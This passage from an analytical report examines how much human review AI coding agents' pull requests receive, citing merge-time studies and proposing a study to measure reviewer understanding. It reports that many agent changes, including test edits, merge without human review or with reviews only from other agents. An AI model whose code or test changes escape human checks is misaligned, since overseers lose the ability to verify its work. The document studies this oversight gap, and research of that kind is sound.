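Published figures for ordinary reviews are much lower than the estimates for the eight-hour task. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites research in which developers at Microsoft spent an average of four hours a week on code review, and open-source developers five. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which the median developer at Google did four reviews a week. Dividing Microsoft's four hours by Google's four reviews gives a rough estimate of an hour per review, although the figures come from different companies and one is an average while the other is a median.

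In the eight-hour example, an hour isn't enough even if k is zero, because reading 300 lines and running the checks takes two hours. So the changes at these companies must have been smaller, or reviewers must have read them faster or checked them less. The reviewers probably also knew much of the code already.

For agents' changes, researchers mostly have data on the time between opening a pull request and merging it. That time includes periods when nobody was working on the pull request, so it is an upper limit on how long any one person spent reviewing it after it opened. It excludes any checking that the person who ran the agent did beforehand.

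Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected pull requests from 2,860 open-source repositories:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge, May 2025 | About 20 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Median time to merge, early 2026 | 2–3 hours | About 8 hours |
| No review comments | 50% | 38% |
| Discussion involved no person except the author | 40% | 22% |

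(For agents' pull requests, the author in the last row is the person who ran the agent.)

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 67 lines in 20 minutes, with no time left to learn about the system or run anything. The 2026 figure allows for more. Reading and checks take 1.1 hours for a 124-line change. If the pull request is open for two and a half hours, that leaves 1.4 hours for understanding, which is enough for a task that would take a person 2.4 hours (with a 58 per cent share and k at 1). But the reviewer would have to start at once and work without a break.

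Merge times may have grown partly because people now review more of the agents' changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12 per cent, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests.

Independent review is more common for agents' changes than for people's if the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer, and less common if that person counts as the author. In the formula, that person has to read the new lines for the first time in either case, but may already know the system and the reason for the change.

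*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found even less human review. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61 per cent had no recorded review and another 23 per cent had reviews only from other agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 16 per cent, but some of their comments were instructions to the agent about what to do next, not assessments of its code.

### Easy changes or shallow reviews

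A quick merge could mean that a change was easy to check, that someone had already checked it, or that nobody did. Dao and colleagues found that 28 per cent of 33,707 pull requests by AI agents merged within a minute. These had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest, and were less likely to touch important configuration files (7 per cent versus 18 per cent).

The instantly merged changes were easier on average, but nobody can review 68 lines in a minute, so any careful reading must have happened before the pull request opened. OpenAI's Codex accounted for about 98 per cent of these instant merges but only 65 per cent of all the pull requests. Easy tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between agents. People who use Codex may read the change in Codex's interface first, or they may trust it without reading it, and the pull request looks the same in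 both cases.

A closer comparison suggests that agents' changes don't always merge much faster. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, sampled 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people, matched by project and period. A randomly chosen pull request by an agent had about a 57 per cent chance of having merged faster than a randomly chosen one by a person. The researchers suggest that agents' tasks may be narrower and better defined, and so quicker to review.

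*On Autopilot?* (2026) also suggests that the pull requests people make with AI mainly deal with easy problems. It compared contributors by how much of the project's code they owned. Merged pull requests from contributors who owned none of it closed after an average of about four hours, and 87 per cent had no human feedback. For contributors in the top half by ownership, the average was about a day, and 61 per cent had no feedback. Easy problems would help explain this difference, since one would otherwise expect reviewers to take more care when the contributor doesn't know the code.

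Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. An unreviewed test can make later reviews less reliable, because reviewers rely on tests to judge other changes. This risk may be easy to miss because changing a test doesn't alter what users see.

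Counts of reviews and comments give some support to the formula's use of changed lines. Dao and colleagues added the two counts for each pull request and found that the total had a correlation of about 0.6 with size. Size alone predicted very well which later pull requests would be in the fifth with the highest totals, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.65 for projects the model was not trained on.

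The same number of lines therefore seems to attract more discussion in some projects than in others. Some systems may take longer to understand, or commenting habits may differ between projects. A reviewer can study a change for six hours and leave no comments, so these counts can't show whether the formula gives the right number of hours.

Reviewers also spend time on changes that nobody merges. Dao and colleagues report that projects accepted 69 per cent of the pull requests that weren't merged instantly. If rejected changes take as long to review as accepted ones, each merged change requires about 1.5 times the review hours that the formula gives.

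### How to measure k

A team can count the changed lines, time its checks and estimate T from similar tasks. It has much less information for estimating k, which has the largest effect on the estimates above.

In some cases, k is likely to be low. The programmers who fixed the yellow bug in Paint had to find the fault before they could correct it, while a reviewer would see the corrected line immediately. A reviewer also judges only one solution, whereas an author may have spent hours on approaches that didn't work.

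For a reviewer who doesn't know the code, k could be well above 1. T includes only the understanding an author gains during the task, and an experienced author may rely on years of earlier work.

METR found that contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers, which gives a rough idea of how much longer a newcomer could need to understand the code. For example, a maintainer might need eight hours for a task, including 4.64 hours for understanding, while a newcomer needs 40. If the rest of the work takes both of them the same 3.36 hours, the newcomer spends 36.6 hours on understanding, or 7.9 times as long as the maintainer.

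That is probably too high for a reviewer, who doesn't have to find the solution, and the contractors may also have been slower at other parts of the work. But it shows why k depends on whose time T describes. A k of 1 may be reasonable if T is the time a newcomer would need, but far too low if T is a maintainer's.

Researchers could measure k by giving the same tasks to authors and reviewers. For each task, they would randomly assign developers who don't know the codebase either to do it by hand or to review an agent's change for it. Repeating this with developers who know the codebase would show how much familiarity matters. Screen recordings, eye tracking and spoken comments would help separate time spent learning about the existing system from time spent reading the new lines, running checks or waiting.

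The researchers would also have to test what each person understood, using questions and hidden faults like those suggested for a study of AI explanations. Otherwise, reviewers who approved a change after a quick look would make k seem lower than it is. The researchers would then calculate k by dividing the reviewers' understanding time by the authors', comparing only people who reached the same score.

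The study would need many participants, or several tasks for each, because people vary widely in how long they take. It should also include tasks of different lengths, because under the formula a reviewer needs four times as long to understand the code for an eight-hour task as for a two-hour one, but much of what the reviewer learns about the system may be the same for both.
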